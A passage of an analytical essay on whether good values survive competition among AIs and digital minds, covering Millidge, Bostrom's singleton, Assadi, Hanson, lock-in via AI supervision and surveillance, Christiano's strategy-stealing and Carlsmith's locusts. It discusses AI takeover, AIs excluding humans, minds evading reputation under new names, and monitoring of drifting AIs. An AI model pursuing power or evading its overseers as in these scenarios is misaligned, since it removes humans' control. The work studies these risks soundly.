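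All these totals assume that the tit-for-tat player remembers past meetings. If she forgot them and treated the other player as a stranger each time, she would always cooperate. At w = 0.9, the habitual defector would then collect 50 points instead of 14, more than the 30 an honest player would collect.

Reputation can do the work of memory among players who rarely meet twice. Suppose that a defector faces a new partner in every round, and that a fraction q of the later partners have heard about her and defect in return. With nine later rounds on average, she can expect

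5 + 9(5 − 4q) = 50 − 36q.

This falls below the honest player's 30 when q is more than about 56%, so cheating leaves her worse off than honesty once somewhat more than half of her partners know her record. A digital mind that could return under a new name, or continue as a copy with no history, might keep that fraction close to zero. Memory would be of little use to its partners unless they could also tell who it was.

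Millidge favours a forgiving version of tit for tat because if one of two strict tit-for-tat players defects by mistake, they take turns punishing each other. Each then averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3 until one of them leaves a defection unpunished.

*Slaying Alexander's Moloch* argues that most of the dilemmas people face are repeated, and that even actual prisoners often cooperate when they play the prisoner's dilemma. This is a fair criticism of Alexander's gloomier examples, but repetition helps less when many people are involved. On the lake, the other farmers could retaliate against Mike by disconnecting their own filters. His income would drop from $999 to nothing, but each of them would lose $699. They need a penalty that falls on Mike alone, such as a fine or a refusal to trade with him.

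### Whether AI populations would meet the conditions

Millidge doesn't claim that cooperation evolves everywhere. He lists conditions for it and has doubts about whether AIs would meet them.

One condition is roughly equal power, because a dictator does not need allies. Gaps in ability between AIs might become very large, but Millidge points out that an AI more powerful than any single rival may still be weaker than its rivals combined. An AI ten times as strong as each of a hundred rivals would have only about 9% of the total power, so a coalition of eleven or more could outweigh it.

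Both sides must also be able to gain from their dealings. People usually find something to trade because each wants many things. Two immortal AIs, one that cared only about paper clips and one that cared only about staples, would have less to offer each other, and each might be willing to continue the conflict for a very long time.

AIs might remember, track reputations and communicate better than people, since they could keep complete records of one another's conduct and exchange internal states directly instead of putting thoughts into words. Their long lives would also give them more repeated interactions, which makes cooperation more valuable.

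Cooperation also requires some way of policing defectors. If AIs could read one another's minds, they might make deception impossible. Millidge cautions that many human values exist to discourage cheating and would have no function in a world where nobody could cheat, though he allows that such a world might still be good.

Millidge's least obvious condition is limited computing power. He regards rules such as "thou shalt not steal" as summaries of a calculation that people cannot repeat each time. Stealing usually brings retaliation, and a person who tried to identify the exceptions would often be wrong. A mind with enough computing power could calculate exactly when theft would pay. It might find that theft almost never paid, and a civilisation of such minds could be orderly, but none of them would value honesty itself. One reader thought that abandoning a rule takes less computing power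 than Millidge supposed, since even the least intelligent people drop a habit once it stops serving them.

Millidge also imagines AIs merging into larger minds, much as single cells once combined into animals. These minds would police their own parts for the equivalent of cancer, and one of them might absorb all the others and become a singleton. He hopes that a mind that grew by attracting members would need values with broad appeal. A reader objected that a merger requires only a bargain that benefits both sides, and neither has to become kinder. For example, an AI that wanted staples and had 1% of the bargaining power could join a mind that wanted paper clips, on condition that the combined mind gave staples a weight of 1%.

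Millidge said he had no good answers to these problems. He provisionally advised giving as many AIs as possible decent and overlapping values, so that they would band together against any AIs without them, and connecting human brains to computers so that people could take part in the AIs' society.

### How the strong treat the weak

That last suggestion addresses the biggest gap in the argument, that AIs might cooperate with one another and leave humans out. Another participant in the discussion observed that competition had produced goodness among humans of similar power, but that our treatment of other species was not encouraging. Millidge had already conceded that cooperation among AIs need not include humans.

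Equality matters so much in the repeated game because a much stronger player, like a farmer taking a hen's eggs, can do better by defecting even when the weaker player retaliates. Suppose that mutual defection gives the strong player 4 points instead of 1. At w = 0.9, defecting throughout now brings 5 + 9 × 4 = 41 points, compared with 30 for cooperating. Since 4 is more than the 3 points for mutual cooperation, defecting remains better however long the game continues and however good the weaker player's memory is.

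Humans might be worse off than an ordinary weak party. One reader argued that people tend to cooperate even when it does not benefit them, which works while everyone else does the same but would make them easy to exploit once selfish minds that copy themselves quickly arrived. Another doubted that trust and affection among machines would matter much if the machines felt nothing. He noted that companies also have reputations and keep agreements, but he did not care about companies in themselves and thought a world of only companies would be dead.

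People do protect some animals that can do nothing for them. Millidge's theory can explain this, because affection is a rough rule that evolved for companions and easily extends to creatures that resemble them. AIs that relied on similarly rough rules might extend them to us. This is least likely for the AIs with the most computing power, because they could work out whom it was safe to neglect.

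## The proposal to put evolution under central control

Alexander wants a superintelligent AI with human values to suppress competition permanently. Ten years earlier, Bostrom argued for a broader version of this remedy. He ruled out the alternatives and concluded that if competition would otherwise destroy what people value, only a singleton could prevent that.

One alternative is to do nothing, perhaps on the grounds that fitter minds deserve to inherit the world. Bostrom replies that if a plague killed every mammal, the germs would have proved fitter, but nobody would think the outcome good. Anyone who wants to intervene can either stop dangerous kinds of mind from arising or change the conditions so that those minds no longer multiply fastest.

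### Stopping dangerous minds from arising

Digital minds could eliminate random mutation almost completely. An upload could check each copy against the original several times before running it. Designers could also encrypt a self-copying machine's instructions, so that a random change would almost certainly break the machine rather than alter its behaviour.

But minds can also change while their software works as intended. An upload may learn something that alters its ambitions, or install an enhancement with unforeseen effects on its character. Two modules that behave well separately may behave badly when combined. A society could rule out all such changes only by forbidding experiment and reorganisation, and Bostrom thinks such a "fossilized world" would be undesirable in itself.

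Even a perfect ban on new variants would come too late, because some people alive now would happily copy themselves in great numbers and give up leisure to do it. If they stayed in the population, selection could favor them without any new variants appearing. Bostrom sees no way of removing them that is both practical and ethical. He would therefore use prevention only where the harm is clear and specific, for example a law against building powerful AIs hostile to human values.

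### Taxing the faster growers

Laws and customs already help determine who leaves many descendants, so Bostrom does not regard changing them as "helping the weak and unfit". A government could ban outsourcing, but the ban would be expensive, since his scenario assumes that outsourcing is the most efficient way to do many jobs. He prefers to tax it and subsidise eudaemonic agents, which would let outsourcing continue where it is most productive.

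Suppose again that the outsourcers and the eudaemonic agents start equal and grow by 5% and 4% per period, this time in wealth. Each period, the government takes 0.5% of the outsourcers' wealth and gives it to the eudaemonic agents. Both groups now grow by 4.5%, and their shares stay equal for as long as the tax lasts.

Bostrom cares about the total resources that eudaemonic agents hold, not about equal shares. He would therefore welcome unconscious robots that made eudaemonic agents richer, even if those agents' share of the economy shrank. He thinks only those robots that threaten to take over the eudaemonic agents' niche need restraining.

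A believer in free markets might say that no tax is needed. Governments do not usually tax investment to encourage people to enjoy themselves, and people who value a eudaemonic life can pay for it themselves. Bostrom gives three reasons why leaving it to individuals might fail.

The first is theft. If the pure growers became immensely powerful, they might seize the eudaemonic agents' property in a coup, steal it bit by bit, or lobby for laws in their own favour. Each side could steal from the other, but he expects the more productive side to gain overall.

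The second is value drift. Suppose eudaemonic agents and pure growers multiply equally fast, but one eudaemonic agent in a thousand loses its taste for play and friendship in each generation. If no agent ever regains it, half the population will have changed after about 690 generations. If one pure grower in ten thousand changes back in each generation, the eudaemonic share will eventually settle at about 9%. As a safeguard, Bostrom suggests that an upload could appoint a copy of its present self to watch over any modification, with the authority to reverse it.

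The third is free riding. Suppose a million people would each pay $100 to ensure that eudaemonic life survived, and $10 from each would be enough. If one contribution raises the chance of success by one in a million, it is worth a hundredth of a cent to the contributor. So everyone keeps their $10, and eudaemonic life disappears although they all wanted to save it.

Theft and free riding are familiar problems, and states already use police and taxes against them. Drift is harder, because the officials who administer those taxes might drift too.

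### Why one country could not do it alone

Suppose the country in the example has a rival of equal wealth whose residents are all outsourcers. The rival grows by 5% per period and the taxing country by 4.5%. After about 960 periods, the rival has 99% of their combined wealth. The tax has stopped selection among the country's residents, but selection now acts between countries. Bostrom adds that a government that foresaw this might drop the tax early, so the damage could begin long before any country was defeated.

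The taxing country has also become far richer over those 960 periods. Like the eudaemonic minority among the growers, it can tolerate a shrinking share unless its rival can conquer it or outbid it for resources.

A singleton could sustain the tax because it would have no rival to outgrow it. One form Bostrom suggests is a stable alliance of leading powers. A singleton might enforce only a few basic laws and barely disturb its inhabitants' lives. It could also allow more experimentation than a society that relied on prevention, since it could step in later if an experiment went wrong. Bostrom thinks better surveillance or lie detection might make a singleton easier to create, and that a series of catastrophes might persuade countries to try.

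Colonies in other star systems would be hard to police from home. Bostrom proposes sending only colonists who fundamentally want to obey the singleton's basic laws, one of which would require them to give their descendants the same desire. That law would also require stricter checks as technology improved, so that the chance of defection approached zero. The chance would have to fall faster than the number of new colonies grew. If the number of new colonies doubled every generation while the chance that each would defect halved, the expected number of defections would stay the same in every generation, and one would almost certainly occur eventually. Bostrom would allow the singleton to postpone settlement until it had the necessary technology.

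### A singleton that emerges from war

Bostrom admits that eudaemonic agents might survive even if nobody set up a singleton in advance. If property rights broke down, he would expect eudaemonic agents and pure growers to join shifting alliances rather than fight as two opposing camps. Unlike plants competing for the same ground, these agents could make deals, and mind-scanning might let them prove that they had permanently bound themselves to an alliance. Rival coalitions would then bid for uncommitted agents, and some eudaemonic agents might obtain an irrevocable guarantee of safety from the coalition that went on to win.

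Bostrom calls such a war a "costly and risky detour". The parties would spend heavily on weapons, many would die, and a doomsday weapon could kill everyone. The victorious alliance would be a kind of singleton, and it would still need taxes or bans to keep evolution among its own members from overturning the agreement. Bostrom concludes that it would be better to set up a singleton without the war.

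The concession makes his conclusion less strict than it first appears. Eudaemonic agents don't need to control the singleton, or even to have wanted one, as long as they have something to offer when the coalitions are recruiting. But if by then they were much weaker than the growers, they might get very poor terms.

### Assadi's three conditions

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, a paper for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Guive Assadi considers two other ways to escape competitive pressure. He calls a future "evolutionary" if competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen beforehand. Such a future could still be good, and the people living in it might well approve of it.

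Assadi's historical example is the rise of agriculture. Farming produces more food from an area of land than hunting and gathering, so farmers became more numerous and gradually drove hunter-gatherers off the best land. Yet early farmers were more malnourished and had more disease. In the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, he conceded that no memoirs survive to show what people at the time would have preferred.

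Assadi argues that an evolutionary future is unavoidable unless at least one of three conditions holds:

1. A world government has a monopoly on force and can ban practices that are advantageous but unwanted.
2. Independent powers coordinate strongly enough to enforce such bans on one another.
3. Defence is so much easier than attack that each power can safely ignore what the others do.

The fishermen of Alanya in Turkey met the second condition on a small scale. In the 1970s they limited the number of licences, divided the water into numbered spots and drew lots for them. Each boat moved one spot along each day. Anyone who found another boat in his spot had good reason to object, so the system needed no outside police. Assadi's example of the third condition is the Andaman Islands, whose hunter-gatherers kept their way of life because no farmers had ships that could reach them.

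The disagreement with Bostrom is partly about terminology, since an alliance that reliably enforced common rules would count as a singleton in his sense. The third condition, that no country could conquer another, is a real alternative to a singleton, because a country that taxed its outsourcers could then keep what it had, however fast its rival grew.

Assadi gives no probabilities of his own. Instead he shows how readers can combine theirs. If W stands for world government, M for multilateral coordination and D for defensive advantage, then

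P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no W) × P(no M, given no W) × P(no D, given no W and no M).

Someone who puts each of the three factors at 70% should expect an evolutionary future with a probability of at least 34%. To get the product down to 1% with equal factors, she would have to give each condition about a 78% chance of holding if the earlier ones failed. This is the main use of the formula. A person can be nearly sure of avoiding an evolutionary future only if she is confident in at least one of the conditions or fairly optimistic about all three. (The figures assume that humanity neither dies out nor loses control to AI first.)

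The formula depends on Assadi's claim that competition must prevail if all three conditions fail. If Millidge is right that competition can preserve friendship and variety, it might produce a future that people would have chosen anyway. Assadi said in the interview that he was more interested in whether anyone could choose the future than in whether it would be worth choosing. So the formula should not be read as a lower bound on the chance of a bad future.

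### How likely the conditions are

Assadi thinks the trends can be used to argue for or against the emergence of a world government. Political units have grown from bands of hunter-gatherers to superpowers, and international bodies now regulate many things that nobody regulated a century ago. But there has never been a world state. One might form by consent, if governments let global institutions use force, or by conquest. The industrial revolution raised Britain from about 1% of the world economy to about 15%, and he suggests that another revolution might take the United States or China from 15% to 95%. Even that might not be enough to defeat an enemy with nuclear weapons.

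He draws on the political scientist James Fearon's work on war to explain why coordination fails. Suppose two countries dispute territory worth 100, the first has a 60% chance of winning a war over it, and each would lose 10 by fighting. War is then worth 50 to the first and 30 to the second, so both would do better with any division that gave the first between 50 and 70.

Two countries may still fight because neither can prove its strength without weakening itself by revealing secrets. Or one may fear that the other will use any territory it gains to demand more. Technology could help with both problems. Cryptography might let a country prove one fact about its arsenal while hiding the rest, and the two sides might jointly build robots to enforce their treaty. But each would have to trust that the other had not sabotaged the robots. In a 2015 programming contest, entrants wrote code that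 appeared to check whether an object was a nuclear weapon but would secretly accept fakes. The winning program approved objects that contained very little fissile material.

Some writers expect advanced AIs to solve these problems by reading one another's code. Assadi doubts this, because the workings of a large neural network may be as obscure to the AI itself as our brains are to us. He also says it is unclear whether future technology will favour defence. He concludes that ruling out an evolutionary future would be "a serious mistake".

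He is no more confident about what to do. If competition has shaped history more than deliberate choice has, people who try to stop it now should expect to have little effect. He does not advocate world government and thinks promoting multilateral coordination may be more promising.

### Hanson's defence of competition

Hanson thinks central control is the greater danger. *Earth: A Status Report*, his reply on Overcoming Bias to Alexander's essay, calls competition at the largest scale "our only robust solution to system rot and suicide". By rot he means the decline in performance that seems to affect organisms, software, legal systems and firms as they age. When a firm rots, a competitor replaces it, but nothing could replace a world government. Its rulers might also forbid settlement of distant places because the settlers would be hard to control.

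He adds that competition has gone on for four billion years without destroying everything of value. Animals have had brains for at least half a billion of those years, and about a hundred billion humans have lived. He believes that on average those lives were worth living. He thinks a desperate gamble on an all-powerful AI would make sense only if every other path led to almost nothing of value, so he sees no need for one.

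Suppose that the AI would produce a future worth 100 if it worked and nothing if it failed. If competition would produce a future worth 1, gambling on the AI is better in expectation whenever its chance of success exceeds 1%. If competition would produce a future worth 60, the AI's chance of success must exceed 60%. Much of the dispute between Hanson and Alexander is about how much the future produced by competition would be worth.

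Four billion years of survival is weaker evidence for a high number than it seems. Bostrom points out that people can only find themselves on a planet where evolution has produced observers. If life had died out early on 99.9% of planets, the inhabitants of the remaining 0.1% would still see an unbroken record of survival. This selection effect does not affect Hanson's claim that past lives were worth living, but he offers no evidence for it, and none of those lives belonged to minds that employers could copy and edit.

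Hanson also accepts that competition will change what his descendants value. He imagines people communicating by text and losing interest in music, which doesn't seem terrible to him. He expects the process to end with descendants who directly value reproduction and so never need to change their values again. The music example makes this sound milder than it is, because a reader who would accept the loss of music might still mind if their descendants valued only reproduction.

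His own remedy for bad situations is innovation, with people testing solutions in small trials whose success would make it easier to persuade others to adopt them. Trials could show how much a tax on outsourcing reduces output. If the loss was small, a country could sustain the tax for longer. But if the loss was substantial, the country would still fall behind its rivals even after a successful trial, the problem that led Bostrom to propose a singleton.

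### Permanent tyranny

Bostrom concedes that a singleton would reduce some risks but might increase others, including the risk that an oppressive regime "could become global and permanent". He leaves open whether anyone should promote a singleton now.

In a passage that Assadi quotes, Caplan argues that a global tyranny might last longer than a national one because its elites would see no freer country to compare with their own. The regime could also stagnate without falling behind anyone, and stagnation would help it survive because "avoid all change" is an easier rule to follow than one that permits change only when it is safe for the regime.

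The fear of lasting tyranny is in tension with Hanson's fear that a world government would rot. If the government rots, even a tyranny will eventually weaken, and competition may resume. If it doesn't rot, it can protect eudaemonic agents for a very long time, but it can also oppress them for just as long. In the worst case, the government lasts long enough to eliminate every independent group and then fails so badly that nobody is left to recover.

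Who sets up the singleton therefore matters a great deal, and there might be little time to decide. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* suggests that if AI progress accelerated sharply enough, the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all human work, could become a world government without anyone planning it. For that reason, the paper favors a project led by a coalition of democratic countries over one run by a single government or a private company.

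### Holding a goal for millions of years

A singleton would also have to last. Assadi notes that a world government that lasted a million years would span only a tiny part of the time remaining to life on Earth. No human government has kept its aims for even a small fraction of a million years. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, argue that past instability is a poor guide to the future, because AGI would remove most of its causes.

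A world government would have no foreign enemies, which have brought down states in the past. AIs need not die and leave successors who disagree with them, as human leaders have. AIs loyal to the institution could also do the jobs of the soldiers and officials who have helped coups succeed by changing sides.

The first step in the proposed mechanism is to store the institution's goals. A written constitution does not record what its drafters would have thought about an unforeseen problem, so the institution could store whole minds, either emulations of its founders or AIs that had studied the founders' wishes in detail, and wake them when it needed a ruling.

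Damage to the stored files would be easy to correct. Suppose that each copy of a digit has a 1% chance of corruption, independently of the others. With three copies, the chance that most are wrong is about 0.03%. With nine, it is about one in 80 million. Keeping copies in many places would protect the files from fires and earthquakes.

The harder problem is drift in minds that are working properly, which also defeated Bostrom's idea of preventing dangerous variants. An AI has to learn in order to do its job, and learning might change what it wants. Finnveden and colleagues suggest several precautions:

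- The institution regularly resets its AIs to an earlier state that it has already tested.
- For an important decision, it wakes several fresh copies of the original judge, gives them the evidence in different orders and lets them compare conclusions.
- AIs that have learned less supervise those that have learned more, and raise the alarm if the latter seem to have abandoned the original goal.

Resetting is the strongest of these precautions because it removes drift without anyone having to detect it. Majority voting is less reliable for minds than for stored digits, since the same bad argument might persuade every copy. Varying the order of the evidence would help only if the order affected the result. Finnveden and colleagues recognise that some ideas might corrupt every judge who considered them, and say that a sufficiently cautious institution could ban those ideas or, in the extreme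 case, halt philosophy and even technological progress. They are most confident about stability lasting millions of years on Earth, because that stability is compatible with complete stagnation.

The institution would also have to deal with opponents. It could assign an AI to watch each person. In 2022, renting computer chips with roughly the processing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour. At that price, watching eight billion people all the time would have cost about $700 trillion a year, about seven times the output of the world economy. If computing became a hundred times cheaper, the cost would fall to about 7% of that output. Finnveden and colleagues think much less surveillance would probably be enough, because the institution would mainly need to stop people from building powerful weapons, founding a rival or escaping into space.

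A tyrant could use every part of this mechanism. But the institution could allow change from a few sources that its founders endorsed, such as democratic votes or moral reflection, and block all others. This is the best available answer to the fears of tyranny and stagnation, though it gives up some security, since voters could also abolish the protection of eudaemonic agents. Resetting the AIs also raises a moral problem if they can be wronged.

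These arguments assume that most of the world's powers would agree to central control and could build AIs that reliably pursue the goals they were given, which nobody has yet shown how to do. Holden Karnofsky, who had relied on the idea of lasting stability in a series of essays about AI, listed it among the series's weakest points. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, on his blog Cold Takes, he called his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy" and noted that no in-depth technical report supported it. *AGI and Lock-in* is much more thorough, but its claims about drift are still arguments about machines that did not exist when it was published.

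Bostrom's singleton can sacrifice growth because it has no rivals. The main exception would be an encounter with an alien civilisation. Hanson estimates that if our descendants expand into space, they will meet other expanding civilisations in roughly a billion years. A singleton that had taxed its most productive members for all that time might then face a rival that had not sacrificed growth in this way.

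## Carlsmith's locusts and the copying of strategies

A government needs to tax or ban fast growers only if agents with better values would otherwise lose to them. Bostrom and Alexander largely assume that agents with better values would lose. In July 2025 Carlsmith gave a public talk in San Francisco on the question "Can goodness compete?" He asked where the disadvantage comes from and how much of it an agreement could remove. He uses "goodness" loosely to mean the things people fear losing, such as consciousness, pleasure, beauty, leisure and concern for the weak. He assumes that in the long run these things depend on agents who care about them and have some power.

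### Useless workers with competitive values

Carlsmith thinks that once AI can do all human work, biological humans will almost never be the most efficient choice for a job, and he doubts that a preference for human priests or poets would change this much. But human values might still do well. He separates three things that often go together: labour, the values that direct it, and whatever those values are about. When a parent hires a guard to protect a sleeping child, the guard does the labour, the parent's values direct it, and the child is what the parent values. Similarly, AIs might earn money and fight wars for people who could do neither, then give them the proceeds. Carlsmith finds this picture strange and doubts many of its details, but it shows how people could lose their jobs and still control the future.

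In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues explain why the first loss might lead to the second. Economies and governments have served people partly because they needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want, so people could gradually lose their influence even if no AI ever seized power. Carlsmith thinks the clearest form of this worry is that competition can penalise some values even when every AI does what its owner wants. But the paper's argument also concerns bargaining power. Someone who owned land and a loyal AI might keep their influence, while someone who lived on state payments would depend on a government that no longer needed their taxes.

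Making an AI pursue the goals its owner chose also takes extra work, which further disadvantages anyone who does it. Carlsmith assumes that engineers have eliminated this disadvantage to see what would remain.

### Waste that everyone regrets

In negative-sum competition, every party ends up worse off than it would under an available agreement. Two countries in an arms race would both prefer smaller arsenals, and most of Hanson's colonists would prefer to burn fewer resources as they colonize space. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about such cases, because nobody wants the waste and better technology may make promises easier to enforce.

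He considers another kind of competition harder to deal with, in which one side's values make it less competitive even though nobody is wasting anything. The winner then has no reason to sign an agreement, because it is doing well without one.

Whether good values have such a disadvantage depends on an assumption that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano examined in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The assumption is that whatever an AI with its own goals does to gain influence over the distant future, a group of humans of similar size can do something equivalent and gain about as much. Christiano is interested in flexible influence, meaning money, territory and other resources that their owner can use for any purpose. If the assumption is true and humans start with 99% of the world's resources, they should keep roughly 99% of the influence without having to suppress anyone.

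The name comes from a proof in game theory. In noughts and crosses, an extra mark on the board never hurts the player who made it. If the second player had a sure way to win, the first player could therefore make any opening move and then use the same method. Both would win, which is impossible, so the second player has no such method.

The usual illustration is a contest between a utilitarian, who wants as much happiness as possible, and a paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that wants as many paperclips as possible. Both need matter, energy, good technology and protection from attack. The utilitarian can copy everything its rival does until the very end, when it makes happy minds instead of paperclips. If their rivalry starts to destroy resources, both have reason to stop, since neither can use those resources once they are destroyed.

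### Rivals that want the waste

Carlsmith's counterexample is an agent with locust values, which wants growth and consumption for their own sake. It has no final project to save resources for. Carlsmith imagines it reaching a new galaxy and burning all of it to get to the next one 1% faster. A paperclip maximiser would be horrified and would gladly agree to ban this. The locusts would refuse because they want to burn galaxies.

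The damage depends partly on where the rivals start. Suppose that a hundred galaxies lie in a row, that whoever reaches a galaxy first keeps it, and that burning each one increases speed by 1%. If a good civilisation and the locusts start from the same end, the locusts will soon be ahead and take nearly everything, unless the good civilisation burns its galaxies too. Burning them would let it keep pace but destroy almost everything it won. If they start from opposite ends, the good civilisation can leave its galaxies unburned and still reach about half of the hundred first.

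Carlsmith says that arms control would fail for the same reason, since locusts might love building weapons. This may be too pessimistic. Suppose each side holds 50 units of resources and the good side has to spend 20 of its units on defence, leaving it with 30. If it instead gave the locusts 10 units in return for a reliable peace, it would have 40 to use as it liked and the locusts would have 60 to consume, so both sides would gain. But the good side would be giving in to a threat, and the locusts would have to prove that they could never attack later. The deal would also increase the locusts' share of resources, which is the outcome the good side wanted to avoid.

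### Other disadvantages

Locusts are an extreme case, and Carlsmith lists more familiar ways copying might fail. Good agents may have moral rules against lying, cheating or stealing that their rivals lack. The most effective strategy may also be harmful in itself, for example because it relies on suffering workers or a tyrannical government. The success of liberal societies is too recent to rule this out.

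Good agents may also have frail humans to protect. Christiano notes that an AI could threaten to release an engineered plague, and that humans could not make the same threat. He adds that humans could instead have the advantage, since machines depend on complex infrastructure that humans might attack. In an emergency, people could go into storage and let their AIs revive them later, though he thinks this will almost certainly not be necessary.

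Persuasion is harder to guard against. If an AI's goal is to do whatever a particular man wants, an enemy can change his mind instead of killing him. He could protect himself by talking to almost nobody, but few people would accept such a life. Some values may also spread more easily than others. Christiano's example is a simple ideology, such as maximising the complexity of the universe, which might win converts more easily than a subtle view of what makes life good.

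A small group can sometimes make a threat that a large group cannot usefully copy. If 1% of agents are willing to destroy the world unless they receive half of it, the other 99% gain nothing by making the same threat. Christiano has no firm view of how serious this problem is.

Finally, people want to use some of their resources now. If humans hold 99% of resources but devote only a tenth of them to the long-run future, while an AI with 1% devotes everything, the AI accounts for about 9% of total spending on the future. Christiano regards this as a one-time gain that the majority could partly reverse, for instance by taxing savings. Wei Dai objected in the discussion that a one-time loss could still waste much of the universe's potential, if people would have given the future more weight after careful thought.

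Wei Dai also argued that an AI that defers to its user's mistakes will do worse than one that ignores them, and that some users will be unable to understand the strategies they need to copy. Christiano answered that the user's instructions could be very general, such as to acquire flexible influence and keep the user in control of it. Wei Dai replied that Christiano seemed to assume narrow instructions when arguing that such an AI would be safe and broad ones when arguing that it would be competitive. This complaint is reasonable, because the broader the instruction, the more the user has to trust the AI's judgement about what counts as control.

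Any of these disadvantages could affect bad agents too. An AI with worthless goals might have scruples, or fragile dependants of its own. When an audience member made this point, Carlsmith admitted that his argument was a little unfair, since he could choose whichever rival would beat good values. Some possible set of values almost certainly has an advantage over ours, but an agent with those values would also have to come into existence.

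Christiano concludes that the assumption, though not strictly true, is close enough to serve as a default, partly because a majority can usually stop a minority instead of copying it. Carlsmith thinks it may well be false in ways that matter. They differ partly because they have different lengths of time in mind. A majority that has just built its first powerful AIs can tolerate a small disadvantage. Over millions of years, the same disadvantage could reduce it to a tiny minority, unless it had used its early strength to keep the rival from growing.

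### Competing first and enjoying later

Shulman had answered the locust case more than a decade before Carlsmith's talk. In *Spreading happiness to the stars seems little harder than just spreading* (2012), he imagines a race between Locusts and Eudaimonians, who like to turn star systems into large numbers of rich and happy lives. The Eudaimonians can expand as fast as possible and put off creating happy lives until there is nowhere new to go. Their probes need only carry an extra instruction to create those lives later, or to obey orders that arrive after launch.

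A probe already has to carry tools, fuel and vast stores of information, so Shulman suggests that the extra instruction might slow it by a trillionth. Over ten billion light years, the Eudaimonians would fall a hundredth of a light year behind the Locusts, and chance collisions with dust would matter more. In an infinite universe even this tiny disadvantage would eventually be decisive, but the expansion of space puts all but the nearest few billion light years out of reach. The race must therefore end, and as it does, burning resources for speed becomes pointless because fewer sites remain to be won.

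Hanson agreed in the comments that this could work for colonists who were patient enough, though he thought it would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that programming self-control into a probe is a different task from finding a human who has it. Another reader pointed out that the plan also requires instructions that never mutate and settlements that their owners can defend. Even if all this works, the Eudaimonians lose whatever the race consumes, which is little if it consumes a small part of each galaxy but almost everything if it consumes whole galaxies, as in Carlsmith's example.

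The same reasoning applies beyond space travel. Any sufficiently far-sighted agent can behave like its most competitive rival for now and use the resources it gains to pursue its own values later. If every agent did so, values would have "decoupled" from selection, which would no longer affect them. One essayist gives at least a 30% chance that this decoupling will never fully happen. The essay's main objection is that postponing one's values works only if one's successors still share them. Ensuring that they do takes effort, which an agent that is happy for any successor to have power can avoid.

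The essay compares such agents to countries that founded colonies without worrying much about whether the colonies would stay loyal. Some broke away, but a few became very powerful and spread their founders' influence anyway. People who avoid unfamiliar ideas for fear of losing their faith are at the opposite extreme. They keep their values but miss opportunities to gain knowledge and power.

Suppose a careful lineage grows by only 4% per period because it checks every successor. A careless lineage grows by 5%, but 2% of its members lose their original values in each period. The number who still hold those values grows by only 2.9%, so anyone who cares about the values should choose to be careful. But the careless lineage as a whole still grows by 5%, so it will eventually outnumber the careful one.

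This result holds only if the members who drift remain careless. If carelessness drifted too, some of the lineage's descendants would become careful and its advantage would shrink. The essay partly allows for this by predicting that selection will favour some intermediate degree of faithfulness, since agents whose successors resemble them also leave more descendants of their own kind.

One critic argued that careful checking would soon take a negligible share of a civilisation's resources. A civilisation that takes stars apart for energy could easily examine a new mind ten times. In the earlier example, a type that started as 1% of the population and grew by 5% per period took 480 periods to overtake one that grew by 4%. If checking used only a millionth of the careful lineage's growth, overtaking it would take about 96 million periods. The critic also doubted that anyone would create a mind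 that wanted only to multiply, since neither a benevolent AI nor a paperclip maximiser would want one as its successor.

The essayist replied that checking might not get easier, because the minds to be checked would keep getting more complex. A superintelligence could probably understand a mind like ours within minutes, but it might not understand another superintelligence that quickly. This reply seems most plausible during a period of rapid improvement, when each generation differs greatly from the last. The critic's argument becomes much stronger once designs change more slowly, but by then selection may already have determined whose values the successors will preserve.

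The essay does not treat continued competition as a complete disaster. Competition would also work against paperclip maximisers, which would have to guard their goal as carefully as we would ours. The essayist estimates that a future controlled by minds that evolved through such competition might be worth 10% as much as one controlled by humans, and suggests trying to raise that figure by designing AI successors whose own flourishing would be good.

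### Attack and defence in space

Postponement also fails if locusts can seize what others have saved. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk gave an 80% chance that defence would be easier than attack in space, and concluded that doing nothing about locusts would lose only about 20% of the future's value. They reasoned that targets in space are distant and hard to reach quickly, so whoever arrives first can protect a site with a small part of its resources.

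An invader also has to stop. Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) quotes an argument that a fleet cannot rely on finding equipment at its destination to slow it down, so it must carry fuel for braking. Even with a perfect engine that turns all its fuel into a beam of light, a ship that brakes from speed v must start braking with

√((1 + v/c)/(1 − v/c))

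times the mass it delivers, where c is the speed of light. This is about 4 tonnes for every tonne delivered at 90% of light speed, and about 14 tonnes at 99%. Peaceful colonists have to brake too, but they need only one working seed to survive, whereas an invader has to defeat a whole galaxy's defences with whatever it brought.

Attackers who only want to destroy do not have to brake. Millidge, who has also written about war between galaxies, considers lasers and projectiles that travel at close to light speed. A laser gives no warning, but the attacker has to aim it millions of years in advance, so it can hit only targets whose movements are predictable. A projectile can change course on the way but arrives after the light from its own launch. If it travels a distance L at speed v, the defender has

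L(1/v − 1/c)

in which to prepare, assuming that it sees the launch. At 99.7% of light speed, where Sandberg estimated that a one-metre probe would begin to melt, this comes to about 3,000 years for a target a million light years away. For a target ten light years away it is only eleven days. The case for defence is therefore much better between galaxies than between neighbouring stars.

The same commenter suggested that the most efficient structures in space may be too large to dodge attacks, so defenders may have to use less efficient ones to be safe. Another problem for defenders is that someone may be able to trigger vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of space into a lower-energy state that would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. The commenter put the chance that some agent could cause this at about 40% but did not count it as a form of attack,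 because nobody gains resources from it. Locusts could use it only as a threat, but a group that controlled very little could use it to blackmail everyone else.

The estimate of a 20% loss assumes that locusts take everything if attack is easier and nothing if defence is easier. But locusts could also defend whatever they reached first. If that was a third of the available galaxies, the expected loss would be about 47%, even with an 80% chance that defence is easier. A strong defence would protect good agents from conquest, but they would still have to join the initial race, and an agent that wanted to reflect before launching would start late.

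### What a locust world might contain

Carlsmith asks how bad it would be if the locusts won. He now regrets the word "locust" because it suggests a mindless pest, and he expects the winners to be highly intelligent. One listener suggested that a superintelligence might still find it most efficient to release a simple blight in every galaxy it reached. Carlsmith agreed this was possible but doubted that a blight could deal with new problems or intelligent enemies for long.

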